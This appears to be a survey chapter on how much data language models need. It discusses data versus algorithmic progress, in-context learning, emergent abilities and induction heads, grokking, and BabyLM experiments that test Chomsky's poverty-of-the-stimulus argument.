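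### Better data or better learning?

Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data, and that models have become little better at learning from a given amount. Beren Millidge made a similar case a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), saying that better data has mattered far more than most recent changes to network design and training methods.

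Some of Patel's evidence is weak. He notes that freely available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, and argues that this is because competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, while training tricks stay secret. But tricks also spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, so we can't infer much from the short lag about whether data or tricks matter more.

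The experiment he published with Han in September 2026 is better evidence. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They measured how much computation each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest scale, better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

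The split is approximate. If the two gains were independent, their combined effect would be a factor of 44, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. The models were also tiny. The largest took 10^19 operations to train, while the biggest training runs to date have probably exceeded 10^26. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. They also say that many improvements in model design made large-scale training possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

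There is some evidence that the quality of text still matters in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results from Nvidia, which trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from different collections. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with the best collection and 53.2 with the worst, a bigger difference than the paper's new network design made. These runs used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as Patel and Han's largest, but were still far below the scale of today's leading models.

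Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested many of the individual improvements in small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold. Two changes had effects that grew with scale. These were the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the adoption of Chinchilla's rule for dividing the computing budget. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, they account for 88% of the gains the team could explain, measured logarithmically.

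Epoch AI criticises the size of this extrapolation, from LSTM runs of fewer than 10^17 operations to as many as 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on text quality. Their findings are still compatible with Patel's, because most of the gain they found came from transformers, which were already in use at the start of Patel and Han's comparison. The Chinchilla change mostly meant using more text for a model of a given size, so it also fits the view that data drove progress.

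*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that scaling alone accounts for more than all of the improvement in the best models' test scores over the period it studies. Patel's claim therefore needs qualifying, since better text matters a great deal, but so does more computation, and the switch to transformers did improve learning. Since 2019, better training recipes seem to have contributed less to pretraining than better text.

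All these studies measure savings in computation, not in data. If parameters and tokens shrink in proportion, a 15-fold saving in computation means using about a quarter as many tokens, and the 3.7-fold saving from better recipes means using about half as many. These reductions are very small compared with a gap of 10,000-fold or more, though the experiment may miss gains that appear only in larger models.

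Slow progress on sample efficiency could also reflect researchers' priorities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed methods that work best at large scale because its computing budgets were growing. Similarly, researchers may have had little reason to look for methods that needed less data while more text was easy to get.

### What data-hungry training has achieved

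An inefficient learner can still become extremely capable. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

AI has also solved famous open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.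 He found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

No training set contained these proofs, so the models did more than repeat their training data. But mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well, because a program can check many answers, which allows almost unlimited practice. The results are therefore weaker evidence about fields where feedback is slow or expensive.

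Training that uses data inefficiently can also make economic sense. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would spend a lifetime reading and could then do only one job at a time. But a company can train a model that way once and use it in billions of conversations.

### Fast learning after slow pretraining

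In-context learning sometimes takes only a single example. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, leading models can often pick up a new notation this way, and they can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once.

Suppose a prompt shows a model how to shorten one diary entry, from "dentist, Tuesday 4 March, 3 pm" to "dentist@03-04/15". The model can then shorten "lunch, Friday 9 May, noon" to "lunch@05-09/12". It has already learned about months, clocks and abbreviations, so it only has to infer the format. The example shows that the month comes before the day, the weekday is left out and the hour uses a 24-hour clock. If a thousand formats were equally likely at the start, choosing one would take only about ten bits of information.

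A transformer uses examples in its prompt through a mechanism called *attention*, which lets it draw on earlier parts of the text when it processes each new token, so an example affects the answer that follows. Once the example is no longer in the prompt, it has to be supplied again for the model to use it.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) measured one limit of this kind of learning. It used the number game, in which a player sees up to four numbers that share some property and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong with them. After seeing a single number such as 15, people accept some nearby numbers and some that follow a rule, such as multiples of five. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. It generalised better with more examples, and with four its judgments matched the predictions of an ideal statistical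 learner about as closely as people's did.

The researchers think that o1-mini favours whichever concept makes the examples most likely, without considering how plausible the concept was beforehand. If the concept is "only 15", a randomly chosen member is certain to be 15. If it is "multiples of five", the chance is one in 20. A learner that uses only these probabilities will always choose the narrowest concept, whereas people seem to weigh several possible concepts by how plausible they are. However, o1-mini dates from 2024, and the instructions encouraged it to answer yes or no directly. The other models in the study did worse, but they are also old, so the results may not apply to current models.

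Pretraining also reduces the data needed for later training that updates the parameters. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without letting them learn from the moves players make when in check, then gave them this training later. To learn to respond to check, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 8% counting a preparatory phase that included no training on those moves.

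The saving was much smaller for an arbitrary rule. The researchers scrambled the labels of the correct moves to make a rule that was just as hard for an untrained model to learn. The pretrained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn this rule as to learn the real one. Pretraining on the rest of the game had taught them much of what they needed to escape check, but less that helped with the scrambled rule.

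This may help explain why developers buy so many expert demonstrations even though their models can learn a notation from one example. A notation combines things the model already knows, while professional work may depend on habits and judgements that people rarely write down. Patel makes a related objection to the idea that pretraining makes up for the whole gap. He says an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model does. His claim is too strong for simple cases, since models can learn a new interface from its documentation, but it may hold for doing a whole job reliably.

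Driving is a harder test. Teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but they have already spent more than 16 years learning how the world works. Byrnes accepts that this makes it unfair to compare their lessons with a self-driving car's full training. But he points out that no existing general learning program could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The original LessWrong poster replied that some ideas are still missing, but gave 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing system could learn, from about two years of varied driving, to drive as well as a person.

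## Whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly as data grows

Scaling laws predict that a model's average loss falls smoothly as its training text grows, but this average can hide what happens to any single skill. For example, so little text depends on adding three-digit numbers that a model could learn to do this within a day without visibly changing the average loss. If abilities appear that suddenly, developers can't tell from a model trained on a little text what it could do after training on more.

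### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored almost nothing on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, performed at chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but a Google model with a similar design and 540 billion parameters later scored above chance. These examples concern model size more than data, because the developers of GPT-3 and many other models trained every size on the same amount of text.

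Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that the whole answer is right = p^10

| Chance of getting each token right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
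|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

As the model makes fewer mistakes at each stage, its score rises from about one in nine to nine in ten. Small tests make this rise look more sudden than it is. A model that gets each stage right half the time answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test.

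When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original scoring. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model's most probable option is the right one.

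This work doesn't show that new abilities will be predictable, although Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported it under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of the tasks. It improved even among models that scored at chance, but they couldn't tell from it at what size the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that large models might still have emergent abilities.

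All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. A program with one wrong token may not run. On a 100-step task where mistakes can't be corrected, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish 90% of the time. The model becomes useful quite suddenly, even though its accuracy on each step improves gradually.

### Jumps that remain under better scoring

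Most studies train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well, others did badly, and few fell in between. This split remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

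The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with size. A chart with one run per size will therefore show a jump wherever a run happens to succeed, and the jump might appear at a different size with another seed.

The amount of relevant data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers 80 times, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they couldn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer. With 10%, they split into a group that could and a group that couldn't. Above 20%, all 80 produced valid answers, though many did little better than guessing among the options.

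In models trained on child-sized amounts of text, at least one ability also seems to start improving only after a delay. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compared the past tenses that models and people prefer for invented verbs such as "veed". The correlation between the two didn't improve over the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. A correlation can show partial improvement, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the delay, though individual models varied a lot.

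### Induction heads

Researchers have a detailed understanding of one sudden change. A transformer has many *attention heads*, and some of them form a circuit that continues repeated patterns. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the circuit helps the model predict "Dursley" next (treating each word as one token).

1. A head in an early layer has already marked every token with the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the mark "came after Mrs".
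2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a token with that mark and finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies what it found, which makes "Dursley" a more likely next word.

The later head is called an *induction head*. The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones, so it helps with names and phrases that never appeared in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning improved at the same time. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting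 the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley" instead.

Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and nearly eliminated it in models made only of attention layers. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, so other mechanisms may also matter.

### How much data induction heads need

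The range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is 19 to 38 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Charpentier and colleagues cited this range to explain why they couldn't test BabyLM entrants with prompts alone. They concluded that models trained on 100 million words don't learn reliably in context.

Later work shows that the range reflects how developers train. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that this formula predicts when the heads start to form, in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

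tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of texts the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and C is the length of each text in tokens. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Using more text per adjustment reduces the number of adjustments needed, but not by enough to keep the total amount of text from rising. Large batches can still save time, because developers can spread the work over many chips.

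In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight texts of 2,048 tokens at a time. The formula predicts that induction heads will form after 39 million tokens in this setup, or about 27 million words. They formed between about 15 and 30 million words, which is within the range that a five-year-old has heard. A shortage of text therefore doesn't prevent induction heads from forming in BabyLM models. If these models still can't learn a task from a prompt, they probably lack something else, such as enough knowledge to recognise the task.

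Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand and put it into an otherwise random network. They used a few statistics from a model trained on 100 million words, but copied none of its parameters. After 30 million words of training, the network's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 20% lower than an ordinary network's. This improvement matched that of a network that started with all the trained model's internal layers.

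Built-in structure clearly replaced some data here, but the benefit was small and temporary. Ordinary networks soon formed the circuit themselves, and by 100 million words the trained model's advantage had shrunk to about 4%.

### Why the change is sudden, and whether anyone can predict it

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces several jumps in ability to the difficulty of finding the few tokens that matter. In one of its artificial tasks, a network sees 16 random bits and has to work out whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. There are 560 possible sets of three. Knowing two of the right bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The network made no visible progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. When the researchers steered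 its attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

They found the same bottleneck in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after a jump into the snapshot just before it, the earlier snapshot gained most of the new skill. The timing of the jumps varied with the random seed, and larger models tended to acquire the skills sooner. Aoyama and colleagues found no such effect of size, but they measured when an attention pattern forms, which may happen before a model can answer a prompt correctly.

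For most of training, Pythia's snapshots are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart, so a change that looks abrupt from one snapshot to the next could still take 16 times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard.

If a skill depends on a known circuit, the formation of the circuit's parts may signal that the skill is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, differing only in their random seeds. The attention head that records the previous token formed first, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs learned to copy repeated patterns. It typically gave 975 steps' warning, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

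Howe then froze the forecasting rule and tested it on new runs. It predicted the time to within 150 steps in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a new language. But when previous-token heads were useful for another reason and the full circuit couldn't form, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. Combining it with an early measure of copying ability removed these false alarms. This is good evidence that sudden changes can be predicted, but only by someone who already knows which skill to expect and how the network will implement it.

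### Which data teach a model to learn from context

The contents of the data matter as well as the amount. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on handwritten characters from many alphabets. In each training item, the network saw eight labelled characters and had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or, if the same character was among the eight, copy it from there. The test used unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, so memorised labels didn't help.

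Networks learned to use the examples when the data were *bursty*, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one item. Names in novels can be bursty too. "Dursley" is rare in English but appears often in some chapters of Harry Potter. In-context learning also improved, and the networks memorised fewer labels, as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. The largest set included rotated and mirrored copies.

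They did both well only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, about as unevenly distributed as words in natural language. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, didn't learn from context even when trained on the same data.

Experiments with text suggest that repetition matters. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads didn't form within a billion tokens when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. In Howe's artificial language, they never formed without repetition.

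The variety of training data can also change the effect of adding more. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers problems in which the answer is a weighted sum of eight numbers plus some noise. Each set of weights was a separate task. The network never saw the weights and had to infer them from up to 16 examples in the prompt. One strategy is to compare the examples with the tasks from training and rely on those that fit best. Another is to estimate the weights directly from the examples, which also works for new tasks.

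With few training tasks, the networks relied on the familiar ones and did badly on new ones. This changed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Adding more examples of the same tasks made the networks rely more on those tasks below this threshold, but made them better at new tasks above it.

Above the threshold, the networks generalised better because they didn't quite reach the lowest possible training loss, which would have required them to rule out new tasks. The threshold rose with the size of the network and the number of weights to infer, so we can't use it to say how many tasks a language model needs.

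### Grokking

Sometimes a network improves suddenly without any new data. For example, a network might train on half of the possible sums on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It soon gets all of those right but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training on the same half, it may suddenly get the others right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this behaviour, which is named after their paper, *Grokking*. Their networks needed more training to do this when the data set was smaller.

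*Agentic Large Language Models* presents grokking as a possible way to keep improving models as high-quality text runs out. This could work for facts that follow a rule, such as sums in clock arithmetic, but not for arbitrary ones, such as birthdays.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, link the long delay to the overall size of a network's parameters rather than to anything inherent in such problems. A network with large parameters can easily fit its training data, but it generalises well only when their size is within a certain range. If they start out too large, the network memorises the data first and takes a long time to reach that range. Using this explanation, the researchers produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

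A large language model usually reads most of its text only once, so it has less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for a similar delay in ten snapshots of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model improved on different groups of questions at different times rather than all at once, often long after its loss on related training text had levelled off. It needed more prior training to improve on mathematics and programming than on common-sense questions.

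Their evidence for leaps within each group is weaker. They grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, and this grouping alone would make each group's score rise at a particular time. The finding that subjects improve at different times doesn't have this problem.

### Variety, volume and general ability

These experiments suggest that the volume of data is often a poor measure of what a model can learn from it. A few tens of millions of words are enough for induction heads if the text contains enough repetition, and training on more examples of too few tasks can make a network worse at new tasks. But variety and volume are hard to separate in ordinary text, because a developer who collects text indiscriminately needs a great deal of it to include many examples of each rare subject. A much smaller collection might work if someone knew what to put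 in it, but none of these experiments shows how small it could be for general skill.

These studies also give little reason to expect general intelligence to arrive in one jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes sharp improvements in specific abilities from abilities that appear without being trained for and from the formation of internal world models. A sharp improvement on one test isn't evidence of the other two. General intelligence would require many skills, and in these studies the timing of a jump depends on the subject, the random seed and the circuit involved. If thousands of skills each appear suddenly but at different times, overall ability will rise smoothly.

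Many skills could still improve together if they all depended on one missing mechanism. Induction heads are the closest known example, because they help with almost any text and cause a visible bump in the average loss. In large models, they formed only 1% to 2% of the way through training, before the models had done most of their learning. Researchers can't exclude a more powerful mechanism that appears later, and they couldn't use Howe's method to predict one that nobody had identified.

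Such a change could also take very little time. If a developer spread Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens evenly over 90 days, the model would process 2.5 billion of them in about 20 minutes. But the developer would still have had to supply all the text the model needed to reach that point.

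## Experiments that train language models on little text

Most scaling studies use far more text than a child hears. A smaller group of researchers trains models on 10 to 100 million words, to see how much a network can learn from roughly as much language as a child gets. They have tested grammar most thoroughly, because linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could learn it from so little language.

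### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children can't learn grammar from what they hear unless they are born with some knowledge of language. His followers often use English questions as an example. From "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?", a child might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules work for short sentences, but only the second works for "The dog that is barking is hungry". It produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while the first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

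In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) lay out the argument that children must have inborn biases specific to language. Children have to find the right rule among many candidates. What they hear is limited, noisy and compatible with several of these rules, yet they reliably learn the right one. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.

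The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a child needs some prior. Chomsky makes the stronger claim that part of this prior must be about language. The weak point in his argument is the step from "it isn't obvious how a child could learn grammar without such a prior" to "a child couldn't". A single learner that had no inborn grammar and learned the right rules from a child's input would refute his claim.

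The evidence may also be less scarce than it sounds. Yang and colleagues cite a count in which sentences that would settle the rule for forming questions make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. But if sentences average five words, 10 million words contain 2 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 2,000.

Language models suit this test because nobody programs grammar into them. They aren't perfectly neutral, since engineers adopted the transformer partly because it worked well on language, but its design contains no rule about questions or clauses. Blind children learn to talk largely without difficulty, so vision can't be essential for grammar, and the models' lack of sight is a smaller problem than it seems.

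### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge has run every year since 2023. Its main track allows 100 million words of training text and a smaller one allows 10 million. The organisers supply a collection for each, though since 2024 entrants may substitute their own text within the same limits. The 2024 collection, which later rounds kept with small changes, contained:

| Source | Millions of words |
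|---|---|
| Recorded conversations with children | 29 |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 26 |
| Film subtitles | 20 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 |
| Everyday British conversation | 8 |
| American telephone conversations | 1 |

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different, ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. A second test, EWoK, uses similar comparisons to measure knowledge of the physical and social world. A third, GLUE, covers tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models receive extra training on each task before being tested.

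The first two rounds of the BabyLM Challenge limited the amount of text but not how often a model could reread it. One 2024 entry went through its text 72 times. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that entries using more computation scored higher, which favoured well-funded teams. The 2025 rules therefore capped total reading, including repeats, at ten times the text limit. Charpentier and colleagues added that rereading text dozens or hundreds of times was implausible as a model of childhood.

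A model in the main track can read its 100 million words of training text up to ten times, for a total of a billion words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object to this repetition because a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended it on the grounds that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence for this assumption.

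### Which methods won

GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both text tracks in 2024. It combines the training tasks of GPT models, which predict the next word from the words before it, and BERT models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Charpentier and Samuel arranged the BERT task so that the network gives its answer one position early, where a GPT model would give it. This let them train one network on both tasks, and it did best with about seven parts of filling in hidden words to one part of next-word prediction. Filling in hidden words may suit small collections of text because hiding different words on each pass turns the same sentence into a new exercise.

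| Model | Words | BLiMP | GLUE | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| Best text baseline | 100 million | 69.2 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Best text baseline | 10 million | 69.8 | 63.3 | 50.7 |

GPT-BERT was trained on a tenth of the text but beat the larger baseline by 12 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Bazin and colleagues found a similar pattern across several studies. An earlier blank-filling model trained on 10 million words scored 80%, while an ordinary GPT-2 trained on 100 million scored 75%. A better training method can therefore improve a model's grammar more than training on ten times as much text does.

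Although GPT-BERT was entered in the BabyLM competition, only about 19% of its training text was transcribed speech and 10% was speech to children, by Bazin and colleagues' count. A third came from educational web pages and another third from Cosmopedia, a dataset that a much larger language model generated. The competition's word limit doesn't count the text used to train that larger model.

In 2025 the organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for behaving like people, such as slowing down at the same words as human readers. The winner on language tasks with 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden, and it scored 58.4. The winner with 10 million words was trained more on the words it predicted poorly, and scored 58.3. These scores can't be compared with those from 2024 because the tests had changed. But the organisers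 also retrained GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, under the new ten-pass limit, and its best version scored 63.0 with 100 million words. No entry in that track beat it, though only four teams took part.

The most popular idea in both years was to imitate childhood by presenting easy texts first, but it seldom helped. In Mueller and colleagues' statistical comparison of the 2024 entries, this approach was associated with scores 3.6 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Ranking texts by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity gave no consistent gains. Bazin and colleagues report better results when the model's own errors determine what it is trained on, as in the 2025 winner with 10 million words. A network may not learn most from the texts that look easy to a person at that point in its training.

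Adding images didn't noticeably help either. In 2024 the organisers offered a dataset with 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. Three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 also fell short. On the text tests, the best 2024 baseline trained with images averaged 65.2, and the best text-only baseline averaged 64.8.

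Results from models trained on captioned web photographs are weak evidence about children, because the captions have little in common with a parent talking about the cup in a child's hand. One of the 2025 workshop papers also argued that the image features supplied by the organisers limited the models' performance. Recordings from cameras on children's heads come closer to what a child sees.

The 2025 round also let a larger model act as a teacher. In the organisers' version, the student, a small GPT-2, continued texts, Llama 3.1 corrected the continuations, and the student learned to prefer the corrections. In the winning entry, the teacher instead scored the student's story completions for coherence, readability and creativity.

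| Model (2025) | Language tasks | Resemblance to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no teacher | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 with a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Winner, with a teacher's grades | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Best GPT-BERT on language tasks, no teacher | 63.0 | 18.5 |

The teacher model's grading seems to have made the student models a little more humanlike but no better at language tasks. Conversation with parents may still matter a great deal to children, since grading a story is a crude substitute for it. Using a teacher trained on trillions of words also makes it harder to tell how much data the students' abilities required.

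### The fourth round

The organisers dropped the separate image and teacher tracks for 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives low participation and poor results as the reasons. Entrants could still use both methods in the text tracks. A new track combined English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers also cleaned the English text after researchers found racist and sexualised passages in it.

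*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) tests whether a built-in bias that isn't specific to language helps a model learn from little text. It builds on the finding that seven-month-old infants who hear patterns such as ABA can recognise them in new syllables. Ordinary attention heads copy information about an earlier word, but some heads in this network instead pass on how two words are related, along with a tag for the earlier word's position. Trained on 10 million words, the network beat an otherwise matched transformer on BLiMP, a test of grammar, with the largest gains on long or complex sentences. Making more of the heads relational brought no further gain.

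Their best model trained on 100 million words ranked sixth of 55 on the leaderboard when they wrote. One of their models also had the highest EWoK score in that track.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition for Chinese, with 18 teams in its final stage. All three track winners were BERT-type models, which use the text on both sides of a word, and this supports one of the English results. The overall winner also used training adapted to Chinese characters.

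### Testing Chomsky's examples directly

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common enough to learn from ordinary text, so a high score doesn't refute Chomsky's argument that some grammar is inborn. Yang and colleagues therefore tested language models on four constructions that linguists use to support that argument.

- **Questions** with a clause inside them, like the one about the barking dog.
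- **Islands**, or parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding**, which determines whom a word like "herself" refers to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", it has to be the girl.
- ***Wanna***, which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

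They trained GPT-2 models on 10, 30 and 50 million words after removing every sentence that directly showed the right rule, and another set on 100 million words with nothing removed. For comparison, they trained a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the previous four and has no way to represent clauses. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, alongside children's results from earlier studies.

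| Construction | Four-word model, 10M words | GPT-2, 10M | GPT-2, 50M | GPT-2, 100M | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 61 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 80 (up to age 5) |
| Islands | 58 | 68 | 72 | 82 | 78 to 93 (ages 4 to 5) |
| Binding | 45 | 53 | 65 | 73 | 89 (age 6) |
| *Wanna* | 77 | 78 | 85 | 92 | no comparable figure |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-2 scored above chance on all four constructions after training on 10 million words without direct examples. They take this as evidence that a network can learn sentence structure from indirect clues.

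The four-word model did about as well as GPT-2 on *wanna* and better on questions, so a model can score above chance on these two constructions without any grasp of structure. The results for islands and binding are more convincing evidence of such a grasp, because GPT-2 did better than the four-word model and kept improving with more text.

No model trained at this scale has mastered questions, the classic example. When GPT-2 was trained on so little text, its score fell towards chance as the amount of text grew, while children improved from 38% to 80% between roughly the ages of three and six. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the children acted out or produced sentences. The original GPT-2, trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, reached 79%, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test. A transformer can evidently learn these rules from enough text, but nobody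 has shown that it can learn them all from the amount of language a child receives.

Including direct examples of the rule, which Chomsky argued are too rare for children to learn it from, made little consistent difference to the models' scores. GPT-2 scored 53.8% on questions when trained on 50 million words without these examples, and 54.1% when Yang and colleagues put them back at their natural rate.

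Giving a model some grammar in advance is another way to test Chomsky's idea. Yang and colleagues trained a network while steering its attention to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, as marked by a parsing program. It did best on three general grammar tests and improved on binding and questions, but not on islands. Among the 2024 BabyLM entries, by contrast, those that built in linguistic knowledge scored 7.3 points lower than the others. Yang's controlled experiment is better evidence, because competition entries differ in many other ways. It suggests that prior knowledge of structure helps a learner with little text, though no version tested closes the gap.

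Training on speech to children doesn't clearly work better than training on other text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of it scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models trained on the child-oriented collection scored much higher on *wanna*, though Wikipedia hardly contains the word. The Wikipedia models scored higher on questions at every size.

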